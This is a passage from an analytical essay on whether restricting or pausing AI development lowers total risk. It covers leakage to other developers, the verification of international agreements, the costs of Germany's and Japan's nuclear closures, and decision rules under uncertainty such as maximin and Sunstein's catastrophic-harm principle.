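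The evidence is strongest for the first group. Italy's ban and the chip controls show that people look for ways round restrictions, though not that the displaced work is more dangerous. Countries also cheat on agreements. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. There is no evidence yet from a civilian AI pause about the effect of a military exemption.

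In the second group, the evidence for an explosion of progress comes only from models, and in Gan's model an overhang can either raise or lower the risk. Past pauses have varied widely in how long they lasted. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power stations until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently, and the ban has lasted for decades. The American government's pause on funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous lasted from 2014 to 2017, and Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted less than a month. California's ban ends only when someone solves a hard problem, and so would a proposed halt to AI until developers can prove it safe. A pause that expires on a fixed date is less likely to become permanent, though governments can renew it.

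A failed call to pause AI training may have damaged the credibility of some who signed it, but it did not end support for slowing down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The developers did not pause, and no catastrophe followed. Yet in July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

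In 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, an American political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation of AI. The group was a response to regulation in general, and similar groups might have appeared without any talk of a pause.

The third group is plausible, since companies often treat regulation as paperwork, but no AI pause has tested it. The dangers in the last group are separate from leakage and could grow even if every developer obeyed the rules.

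Bostrom also mentions possible good side effects. For instance, a failed campaign for a pause might lead governments to fund more safety research as a compromise. Such co-benefits are as hard to measure as most of the harms.

### How an agreement lowers leakage

Leakage also depends on who pauses. A leading company can pause alone and use up its lead, which needs no new law and ends when a rival catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive, but he thinks leads are now only a few months long and isn't sure who is ahead. A government can stop every company in its country for longer, but foreign developers can carry on. An international agreement covers more of the developers who would otherwise take over the work.

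In the earlier case, 60 per cent of the work reappears at twice the risk, so the restriction backfires. If an agreement also stops the developers who would have done two-thirds of the displaced work, L falls to 0.2. If s stays at 2r, total risk is then 60 per cent lower than with no restriction. But the remaining developers may be the most secretive or careless ones. If their work is four times as dangerous as the original, total risk is still 20 per cent lower. If it is more than five times as dangerous, the agreement backfires too.

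An agreement lowers L only if countries can check that the others are complying. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States and China would declare their computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train models only at audited sites and would have to make their research open. The group thinks auditors working inside the companies would be enough for an American rule. It wants checks on the hardware, such as devices that monitor network traffic, for an agreement between governments that might cheat. Inspectors would also have to look for "dark compute", chips that a country has kept outside the agreement.

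Much of this technology still needs development. The AI Futures Project expects that if governments made a deal without preparing for it, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. Governments can prepare without committing to a pause. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare methods of verification, and that countries with national AI institutes work on them together.

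Even a well-monitored agreement can weaken with time. Gan points out that a country's computing power keeps growing while it obeys a pause, so if it later cheats, it can catch up to the paused leader sooner. In his example, catching up would take the follower 12 months at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond. Deterring cheating therefore requires more monitoring, and the cost eventually exceeds what the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

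With Gan's figures, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also carried out matching safety research that the other could verify, the agreement could last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would make it unworkable from the start. These exact durations depend on assumed values for what each country gains. The model's monitoring cost includes only the money spent, not the harm from inspectors learning military or commercial secrets.

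The AI Futures Project's plan calls for a five-year pause, so on these figures it would need much cheaper monitoring, faster responses to cheating or limits on the growth of computing power. Bostrom suggests a more modest agreement for when American and Chinese developers are equally advanced. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would verify that their biggest AI centres were idle. A suspension of a few months would end well before Gan's 18.9-month limit. But that limit assumes a follower six months behind, and if the countries were equally advanced, each would have less time to respond if the other cheated.

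## How to count other dangers that rise when AI is restricted

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany began closing reactors to protect people from a similar accident, but air pollution from the coal plants that replaced their output killed people. Restricting AI could also raise dangers other than the one it targets. Defenders might lack tools to stop cyberattacks, and humanity might wait longer for protection against pandemics or war. Economists have measured the effects of the reactor closures, but most claims about AI's effect on other dangers rest on models and judgement.

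### What replaced the reactors

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) studied the closure of ten of Germany's seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017 in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. To separate the effect of the closures from the rapid growth of wind and solar power and changes in fuel prices, they trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about power plants, demand, prices and weather, then used it to predict each plant's output with and without the closures.

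The closures removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, more than a third of the nuclear total. Hard-coal plants replaced about 28 of those terawatt-hours, imports 10 and gas 8. Emissions of the main local air pollutants rose by roughly 12 per cent, which caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at $12 billion a year, mostly from these deaths. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the final version, so their estimate of deaths may also be lower.

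Closing the reactors made a nuclear accident less likely, but a rough calculation suggests that this saved far fewer lives than the resulting pollution took. Suppose an accident would kill 50,000 people, which is more than most estimates of the eventual toll from Chernobyl. To offset the 1,100 pollution deaths a year, the closures would have to prevent one such accident about every 45 years. With ten reactors, that is one accident per 450 reactor-years. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years with one accident on that scale. Even if the true toll from pollution were only a quarter as high, the closures would have to prevent one accident per 1,800 reactor-years to offset it.

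A restriction can also speed up the development of alternatives to what it restricts. After deciding on the nuclear closures, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 per cent. But *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reported that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

In Japan, which shut down all its reactors after the accident, the harm came from higher electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found in a 2019 working paper that the switch to fossil fuels raised prices by as much as 38 per cent in some regions and much less in others. They used these differences to study deaths in 21 large cities. Where prices rose, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional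 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in these cities, which had about 28 per cent of Japan's population.

Neidell and colleagues compared the cold-weather deaths from Japan's nuclear shutdown with an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima. But the shutdown could not have saved people who died because of an accident that had already happened, so the comparison should be with deaths from future accidents at the closed reactors. Japan could also have prevented many of the cold-weather deaths by subsidising heating, whereas no subsidy would have made Germany's coal smoke harmless.

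To count the dangers that rise when AI is restricted, an analyst needs to find out what people will use instead. A hospital that has to switch off an AI system that detects intruders goes back to whatever protected it before, much as Germany went back to coal when it closed nuclear plants. Delaying a model that doesn't exist yet doesn't remove any protection people already have, but it may leave them facing existing dangers for longer.

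The target risks also differ greatly in size. A reactor accident might kill tens of thousands of people, so deaths from coal can outweigh it. An AI catastrophe might kill everyone, so lowering its yearly chance by one in seven million would save an expected 1,100 lives a year. AI can also add to the dangers it might reduce, whereas a reactor doesn't produce the coal smoke it helps to avoid.

### Computer attacks and hurried repairs

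Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations to give them a head start in repairing software flaws. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals with such a model would find 200 serious flaws in widely used programs. If everyone gets the model at once, defenders repair 120 of them in time and criminals exploit the other 80. If the company withholds the model from everyone and a rival releases a similar one six months later, criminals still exploit 80 flaws, but at a later date.

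Now suppose defenders have the model to themselves for those six months and repair 600 of the 1,000 flaws. When criminals get a similar model, only 80 of the 200 flaws they would have found are left. Defenders repair 60 per cent of these in time, so criminals exploit 32. The limited release is better than both alternatives, unless someone leaks the model to criminals early. But a stronger model will find flaws that this one missed, so defenders will need a head start with each new model.

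Fixing software flaws can also do damage. Several large organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, had outages in mid-November 2026. The Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed one of these outages, at the National Security Agency, to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

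Defenders must choose between repairing a system immediately and testing the repair first. Suppose an untested repair has a 2 per cent chance of causing an outage, and two weeks of testing lowers this to 0.2 per cent. If a break-in and an outage do equal harm, testing is worthwhile as long as criminals have less than a 1.8 per cent chance of exploiting the flaw in those two weeks. If a break-in does ten times as much harm, the limit is 0.18 per cent. A limited release keeps the model away from criminals while defenders test, so it can reduce both break-ins and outages.

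Organisations outside the group can still be worse off for a time. Attackers can study a published patch to learn where the flaw was, which puts a small hospital that installs updates late in more danger than before. Graham and Wiener would call this a risk transfer. Anthropic could reduce it by helping such organisations install patches quickly, or by giving more of them access, though wider access makes a leak more likely.

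Defenders may have less of an advantage in biology. A software patch can reach millions of computers within hours, but a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, and some people refuse it. Vaccine researchers would therefore need a much longer head start. Evidence that AI favours defenders in computer security doesn't show that it would favour them in a pandemic.

### Waiting while other dangers continue

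If superintelligence would protect humanity from engineered diseases, nuclear war and other dangers, every year of delay leaves people exposed to them for another year. Binder weighs this exposure against the safety gained by waiting, using a model which assumes that a safe launch would end all other threats to humanity's survival and that a failed launch would kill everyone.

Let S be the chance that humanity survives until the launch, and q the chance that the launch is safe. The chance of a good outcome is S × q. Waiting raises q through safety research but lowers S, which falls each year by the background risk d. It pays to wait as long as:

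yearly increase in q ÷ q > d

Suppose an AI launched today would have an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a year of research would raise this to 82 per cent, a proportional improvement of 2.5 per cent. If the background risk from other dangers is 0.1 per cent a year, waiting gives a 0.999 × 0.82 = 81.9 per cent chance of a good outcome, which is better than launching now. If the background risk is 3 per cent a year, waiting gives 0.97 × 0.82 = 79.5 per cent, so launching now is better.

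With that background risk of 0.1 per cent, and research that removes about a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting lowers the total risk only until the launch risk falls to about 1 per cent. But a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. A government that sees a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed by nuclear war would launch at a risk of about 9 per cent. Reducing the danger of war could therefore persuade governments to wait longer, even without any restriction on AI.

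The answer depends heavily on how fast research makes AI safer. Gan applies a related condition to a regulator who wants to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI near or below 1 per cent and delay development by no more than a year. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows without new safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all the developer's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as this assumes, no rule can meet both limits.

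Binder's assumption that safe AI would end every other danger is generous. If AI only halved the background risk, from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, Bostrom's timing formula would put the stopping point at about 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Reaching that lower point would take about seven more years of research. If AI raised the background risk instead, the formula would give a negative number, and other dangers would be no reason to launch.

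AI could well raise these other dangers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. A background risk of 0.1 per cent must therefore come almost entirely from human activity, such as weapons and engineered diseases, and AI might make both easier to produce. Aschenbrenner warned in an earlier essay, described in *AI acceleration* (Faster, please!), that superintelligence could give many people cheap access to new means of mass destruction.

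An analyst should therefore count AI's net effect on each danger. Suppose a model would prevent two of the ten pandemics expected over the next century but help someone start one more. Withholding the model would then forgo protection from one pandemic on net. If the developer could block the model's help with dangerous viruses but still offer its help with vaccines, withholding the whole model would forgo protection from two, so it would be better to restrict only the dangerous uses.

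### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological growth can make humanity safer in the long run, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. In their simplest model, each level of technology has its own yearly risk of catastrophe. Total risk depends on how many years people spend at each level, and faster growth means fewer years at the dangerous ones.

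Suppose humanity must pass through three stages before technology makes it almost perfectly safe. Each stage lasts 50 years, and the yearly risks of catastrophe are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 per cent. The total hazard is 50 × (0.001 + 0.005 + 0.001) = 0.35, which means about a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. If growth were twice as fast, each stage would last 25 years, the total hazard would halve, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 16 per cent. People would reach the dangerous middle stage 25 years sooner, so they might conclude that faster growth had made them less safe.

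Stopping in the first stage would leave humanity with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent that never ended. After 350 years, it would have faced as much danger as in passing through all three stages at the original speed, even though stopping would feel safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly argue that the yearly risk might have been lower with the technology of 1924, but that people who went back to it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

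The argument works only if the stages lead to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect this. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on safety. The danger may therefore rise at first and later fall, as pollution has in some countries that grew rich. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve.

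But wealth may come too late to help. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if developers fix an AI's values before people realise that growth is raising the risk of extinction, they may underestimate the danger and fail to act. Rivalry can also keep governments from spending new wealth on safety, since a richer country can afford more weapons as well as more protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy can reverse their result.

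Safety measures must also keep up with dangerous technology. In one of their examples, safety improves on a fixed schedule, while the danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^k after t years. The yearly hazard is the product of the two:

(1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

If k is 0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all future time, which leaves a 14 per cent chance of survival. If faster growth raises k to 1.5 and safety measures don't speed up too, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. Speeding up AI could have this effect if its abilities advanced much faster than the means of controlling it.

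The argument for speed also depends on the source of the danger. The three-stage example contains only state hazard, which falls when people spend less time at each stage. Step hazard comes from the advances themselves. Faster growth doesn't reduce it if each advance is equally dangerous at any speed, and increases it if haste makes advances more dangerous. If all the danger comes from such steps, stopping altogether is safest. Training a new AI model is such a step, so the argument for speed is weaker for AI than for, say, escaping a long nuclear standoff.

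Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is an argument against stopping all technological growth, but not against every restriction on AI. In the earlier 2024 version of the paper, they say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. They suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research.

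### The powers a ban needs

A government that bans some kinds of AI has to find out who is building them. The more people who could break the ban, the more people the government has to watch. MIRI's draft treaty extends to the third row of this table and, because it restricts research, to part of the fourth.

| What the restriction covers | What governments would need to watch | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
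| New models from the largest companies | A few companies' tests and records | Officials favour some companies or leak their secrets |
| Very large training runs | Big data centres and sales of advanced chips | Governments cut off computing power to political opponents |
| Small clusters of chips | Thousands of businesses and universities | Inspectors search private premises on weak evidence |
| AI research and home computers | Researchers' messages and ordinary people's machines | Censorship and routine surveillance of the population |

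Suppose inspectors use a test that wrongly flags one innocent site in a thousand. If they checked 10,000 data centres, they would get about 10 false alarms and could investigate each one carefully. If they checked a billion home computers, they would get about a million, and would have to ignore most of the alarms or investigate huge numbers of innocent people.

The worst form of abuse could itself be an existential catastrophe. Faster, please! describes the philosopher Toby Ord's "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian government uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. An analysis has to count two opposing effects of an AI ban on this risk. A ban could make such a government more likely by creating powerful inspectors with authority everywhere, but it could also make one less likely, because advanced AI would help a dictator monitor people and replace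 soldiers who might refuse orders.

Each extension of a ban needs its own comparison. Suppose a ban on very large training runs lowers the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of a permanent global dictatorship by 1 point. Even someone who thinks such a dictatorship is as bad as extinction should support the ban. Extending it to home computers might lower the chance of extinction by another half a point but raise the chance of dictatorship by 2 points. The whole package would still be better than no ban, by 2.5 points, but the narrower ban would be better by 4. (These figures are invented.)

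The danger also grows the longer a ban lasts. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that a government turned its enforcement powers against its opponents, the chance of this happening at least once during a 30-year ban would be 26 per cent. Legislators can reduce this risk by giving the powers an end date, requiring a court's approval for searches, and having inspectors from several countries work together.

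Enforcement could also fail suddenly. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes a similar danger in a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles last only five or ten years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise rapidly, and people would face a second catastrophe while still dealing with the first. A long AI ban might have the same weakness. If a war ended inspections, countries could use their stored chips to race for better AI weapons when they were least likely to cooperate on safety.

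### Comparing two catastrophic risks

Governments could use nuclear explosives to push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth, but keeping explosives for this purpose might make nuclear war more likely. Seth Baum, who directs the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, analysed this tradeoff in 2019, and the institute summarises his findings in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*.

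Baum needed to know the size of each risk and how much a nuclear deflection programme would change it. Asteroids are perhaps the best-measured global catastrophic risk, although how a large impact would affect people is still uncertain. The programme's benefit is smaller than the whole asteroid risk because other methods could deflect many asteroids. Nuclear explosives may be needed only for the largest and most imminent ones.

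The effect on war is much harder to estimate. Nuclear weapons make a major war more destructive, but they may also make one less likely by deterring attacks. Baum therefore could not be sure whether having more of them, or keeping them longer, would raise or lower the total harm from war. He thought a nuclear deflection programme would tend to increase risk overall, but he had low confidence in that judgement.

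An example with invented figures shows why this uncertainty matters so much. Suppose the explosives would prevent a one-in-a-million chance per century of a catastrophic impact, and the chance of an equally deadly nuclear war is 1 per cent per century. If the programme raised the chance of war by one ten-thousandth of its current level, it would cancel the whole benefit. Nobody could measure such a small change, so knowing the asteroid risk precisely is of little help when the side effect involves a much larger risk.

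For AI, the target risk may be larger than the countervailing risk. Suppose a restriction would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, and the chance of extinction from a pandemic over the same period is 0.1 per cent. Even if the restriction doubled the pandemic risk, total risk would still fall by about 0.9 percentage points. But someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent would expect the same proportional cut to reduce that risk by only 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of what doubling the pandemic risk would add.

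An analyst doesn't always need to know whether each side effect raises or lowers risk. If the restriction lowers AI risk by 1 point and changes the risk from war by at most 0.3 points either way, it lowers total risk in every case. If it could change the risk from war by 2 points either way, the analyst has to learn more about that effect before recommending the restriction, or look for a design that affects the risk from war less. Baum made a similar suggestion about asteroids, pointing to the less controversial methods of deflecting them.

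## Small probabilities, unknown odds and irreversible loss

Baum could start from a fairly well-measured asteroid risk, but nobody has measured the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Experts' guesses run from almost zero to near certainty. The loss would also be vast and permanent, which makes an AI catastrophe the hardest case for any method that compares risks. Even a tiny probability of such a loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation, and people who can't agree on any probability may be unable to do the calculation at all.

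### When a tiny probability decides the sum

*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) describes a hypothetical official who can pay for one of two programmes. One would cut air pollution and very probably save a few thousand lives. The other would fund research to keep terrorists from developing a bioweapon, with a very small chance of preventing human extinction.

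Suppose the first programme would certainly save 5,000 lives. The research would save an expected 8,000 if it had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, but only 4,000 if the chance were one in two million, and nobody can tell those two probabilities apart.

Putting a price on extinction doesn't remove the difficulty. Richard Posner, then a federal judge, tried it in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He valued the six billion people then alive, and an arbitrary six billion in future generations, at $50,000 each, for a total of $600 trillion. Wiener (2005), reviewing the book, noted that the American government used about $7 million per life to assess health rules. At that value, the six billion people then alive would come to $42 quadrillion, 70 times Posner's total. Posner had deliberately chosen a low figure to show that some precautions against catastrophe would be worthwhile even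 so.

One of his examples was a particle accelerator. Some scientists had suggested that its collisions might create a "strangelet", a clump of particles that would turn the Earth into a small, dense ball. Suppose the chance of this is one in ten million each year the accelerator runs, and the experiments are worth $250 million a year. If extinction costs $600 trillion, the expected loss is $60 million a year and the accelerator should run. At $42 quadrillion, the expected loss rises to $4.2 billion a year and it should close.

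### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

The sum is even less stable when the possible outcomes are *fat-tailed*, meaning that extreme events are more common than a bell curve would predict. Human height follows a bell curve fairly closely. About 95 per cent of American men are between 5 ft 3 and 6 ft 3, and nobody is known to have reached nine feet. Monthly changes in share prices are fat-tailed. Between 1871 and 2021, the biggest monthly rise in the main American share index was about 50 per cent and the biggest fall about 26 per cent. Phillips-Robins calculates that a bell curve with the same average and spread would have produced extremes of only about 16 and 15 per cent. Pandemics are fat-tailed too, and a few of the worst account for most of the deaths.

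This table uses invented figures to show why the tail matters. Each loss is ten times as large as the one before. It is a hundred times less likely in the thin-tailed case, but only ten times less likely in the fat-tailed case.

| Size of loss | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: expected loss | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
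| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001% | 0.0001 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

The thin-tailed losses add up to about 0.11 however far the table continues. The fat-tailed losses grow by 0.1 with every row, so their total has no limit.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman used this kind of reasoning in a "dismal theorem" about climate change. Economists usually assume that a given loss of income hurts a poorer person more. Under one common formula, halving a person's consumption lowers their welfare by 1 unit, halving it again lowers it by 2, and halving it a third time lowers it by 4. The loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the probability of such losses falls too slowly to offset their growing size, the expected loss is infinite, and society should give up almost all its income to reduce the risk.

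Weitzman also explained why poor evidence can produce a fat tail. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, but researchers have to estimate its spread from a few observations. The spread could be much wider than they estimate, so they must treat extreme outcomes as more likely than a bell curve would suggest. This applies strongly to superintelligence, since nobody has observed a case.

Critics rejected the infinite result. Phillips-Robins points out that extinction limits the loss, and that people don't treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad, since they accept small risks of dying in exchange for other things. The economist Robert Pindyck showed in 2011 that the result no longer holds if there is a limit to how much a little extra consumption can matter to a desperately poor person. A thin-tailed risk can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. William Nordhaus, who pioneered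 economic models of climate change, argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions.

These replies deal with an infinite loss, but the result can still depend largely on the chosen limit, which an analyst may have to set by judgement. Suppose the tail is a little fatter, so that each tenfold larger loss is only five times less likely. The expected losses are then 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on. Their total is 0.7 if the worst possible loss is 1,000, and 6.3 if it is a million.

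An infinite loss would be useless for comparing risks. If launching superintelligence and restricting it each had an infinite expected loss, subtracting one from the other would give no answer. If the loss has a finite limit, an analyst can at least ask which choice makes the catastrophe more likely.

Most regulations don't raise these problems. From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews regulations. His paper *The Real World of Cost-Benefit Analysis* reported that the most difficult problems came up quite rarely among the more than 2,000 regulatory actions he helped to oversee. Officials need a theory of fat tails to assess a ban on superintelligence, but not to assess a school's ban on chatbots.

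### Far-fetched threats on both sides

If a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh thousands of certain deaths, anyone can make a case for stopping something by suggesting that it might end the world. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over a wallet. However little the victim believes him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

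Ignoring small probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one rescue is certain to save one life and another has a 99 per cent chance of saving ten. Most people would prefer the second. Each further step multiplies the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99, which again looks like an improvement. After 2,000 steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in 500 million. Someone who rejects that gamble has to say which step was a mistake, and none of them looks like one.

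Phillips-Robins thinks that sensible estimates usually avoid the trap, because larger claims deserve more doubt. An official might give a 10 per cent chance to a claim that a rule would save 1,000 lives, for an expected 100 lives saved. She might give one chance in 20,000 to a claim of a million lives, for an expected 50, and one in 50 million to a claim of a billion, for an expected 20. The expected number of lives saved then falls as the claims grow. But this reasoning doesn't apply where somebody has independent evidence of a large danger.

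Many AI researchers consider catastrophe far more likely than the outcome promised in Pascal's mugging. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. These estimates are judgements and may be much too high, but someone who accepts one can favour restriction without relying on tiny probabilities. A single measure, such as hiring one more inspector, might lower the risk by only one in a million, but slightly reducing a substantial risk is different from acting on a far-fetched threat.

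When threats are far-fetched, both sides can name them. A campaigner may say that a new model has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. Its developer may answer that without the model, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a virus will kill everyone because nobody noticed it. If neither has better evidence, the two threats cancel out. If the first chance is actually two in a billion, the difference is one in a billion, or about eight expected deaths among people now alive. Preventing those wouldn't justify a restriction certain to cause 50 deaths.

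Wiener's review of Posner made a similar point about precautions in general, arguing that anyone who worries about unlikely catastrophes should also worry about the ones that precautions could cause. An attempt to deflect an asteroid might split it into pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth, and a tax on greenhouse gases might encourage a new source of energy with a very small risk of its own. Wiener also warned that the list of possible disasters is endless, because people can imagine more of them as they consider lower probabilities. An analyst therefore has to set the same standard of evidence for the original risks and the risks from precautions before listing either.

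### Acting without odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put a probability on each outcome, from uncertainty, where they can't. Roulette involves risk, but the chance that AI will cause horrific harm in the next 50 years may be uncertain in Knight's sense. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether that chance is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing.

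Phillips-Robins considers the distinction useless to governments, because they have to act anyway. Someone whose friend suggests a restaurant during an outbreak of disease must go or not go, and her choice shows roughly how dangerous she thinks it is. Suppose a safe launch of an AI system would be worth 100 and a catastrophe −1,000, while not launching is worth 0. Launching breaks even when:

(1 − p) × 100 = p × 1,000

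This gives a p of about 9 per cent. An official who cares only about the average result and allows the launch is acting as if the risk were below that, even if she refuses to name a number.

Another argument comes from betting. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AI causes a catastrophe this century, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. She has spent $1.20 and will get back a dollar either way. People whose bets break the rules of probability can lose money whatever happens, so they have a reason to keep their probabilities consistent.

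Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strange noises. An observer could infer probabilities from their behavior, but that wouldn't mean the dogs knew the odds. Similarly, a probability inferred from an official's decision may not be based on any evidence.

Both arguments have some force, but the official needs to know only whether the risk is above or below 9 per cent. Sunstein calls it *bounded* uncertainty when people know the range but not the probabilities within it. If she is confident that the risk lies between 1 and 5 per cent, she can allow the launch. If the range is 5 to 20 per cent, she can't decide from this comparison and needs better evidence or another rule.

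### What maximin can and can't decide

Maximin needs no probabilities because it compares only each option's worst outcome. The next table shows maximin applied to the same launch in two situations. In the first, only AI could destroy humanity, so the worst outcome of a restriction is the loss of some benefits. In the second, a war or an engineered disease could also destroy humanity while the restriction is in force.

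| Choice | Best outcome | Worst outcome if only AI could destroy humanity | Worst outcome if other dangers could too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 0 | −20 | −1,000 |

In the first situation, maximin favours the restriction, because losing 20 is better than losing 1,000. Economists have long objected that maximin implies infinite risk aversion. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 per cent chance of a serious danger that the trials missed. Maximin would reject the drug. Sunstein answers that the objection does not apply, because people usually recommend maximin only where nobody knows the odds, and here the odds are known.

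A stronger objection is that following maximin can use up the money needed to deal with other dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces ten possible catastrophes of unknown probability and ten lesser dangers, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. Each is expensive to prevent. Under maximin, the society spends its money on the catastrophes first, and after preventing one it may have nothing left to prevent a very bad harm that is almost certain to happen.

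In the second situation, maximin can't rank the options because their worst outcomes are equally bad, even if launching has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and restricting has one in ten thousand. Phillips-Robins makes this point about pandemics. Various policies lower the chance of a terrible pandemic, but none removes it, so comparing only their worst outcomes gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. The second situation is the realistic one for AI, since almost nobody thinks that restricting it would make humanity perfectly safe.

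Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describes a more flexible approach. The law professor Daniel Farber thinks that some odds really are unknown, and suggests that agencies compare several models of what might happen. They would then weigh the worst and best results for each policy. If α is the weight on the worst result, each policy's score is:

α × worst expected result + (1 − α) × best expected result

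Suppose an optimistic model gives launching a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and restricting 0.1 per cent. A pessimistic model gives 30 per cent and 3 per cent. With a gain of 100 from a safe launch, no gain from restriction and a loss of 1,000 from catastrophe, the expected results are:

| Choice | Optimistic model | Pessimistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | +89 | −230 |
| Restrict | −1 | −30 |

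Launching scores higher if α is below about 0.31, and restricting scores higher otherwise. This comparison gives an answer even though both choices could end in catastrophe, because each model includes rough probabilities. Agencies would still have to decide which models to include. Adding a wildly pessimistic model, in which restriction leads to nuclear war half the time, makes restriction look far worse.

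The value of α also depends on attitude. Farber compares it to the balance between hopes and fears. He cites experiments in which people prefer to bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls over one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. This preference violates the standard theory of rational choice, but Farber thinks it can be sensible outside a laboratory. If two models of the same danger give completely different results, people probably don't understand the danger, and both models may be wrong. That is a reason to give bad results some extra weight, but it doesn't determine how much.

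### Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm

In his 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein had already looked for a middle course between expected value and maximin, and proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. He argued that people sometimes fail to grasp the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and that politicians put off precautions with immediate costs and delayed benefits.

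Farber describes three versions of increasing strictness. Under the mildest, regulators should consider even very unlikely catastrophes. Under the next, they may pay for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. Under the strictest, they should in some cases identify the worst outcome and try to eliminate it.

The insurance version is the most useful for AI. A homeowner might pay $1,000 a year to insure a $500,000 house against a fire that has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying it. Her expected loss is only $500, but she pays twice that because losing the house would ruin her. Similarly, a regulator willing to accept at most 25% more deaths than the expected number prevented would barely accept the delay that causes 1,000 deaths and saves an expected 800 lives.

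But the margin has to cover catastrophes on both sides. If the delay also raised the risk of war enough to cause an expected 300 deaths, and such a war would be just as catastrophic, the regulator should give those deaths a quarter more weight too. The delay would then cause the equivalent of 1,375 deaths and prevent the equivalent of 1,000. Insurance counts more heavily against whichever choice is more likely to end in disaster, whether or not that choice is to restrict AI.

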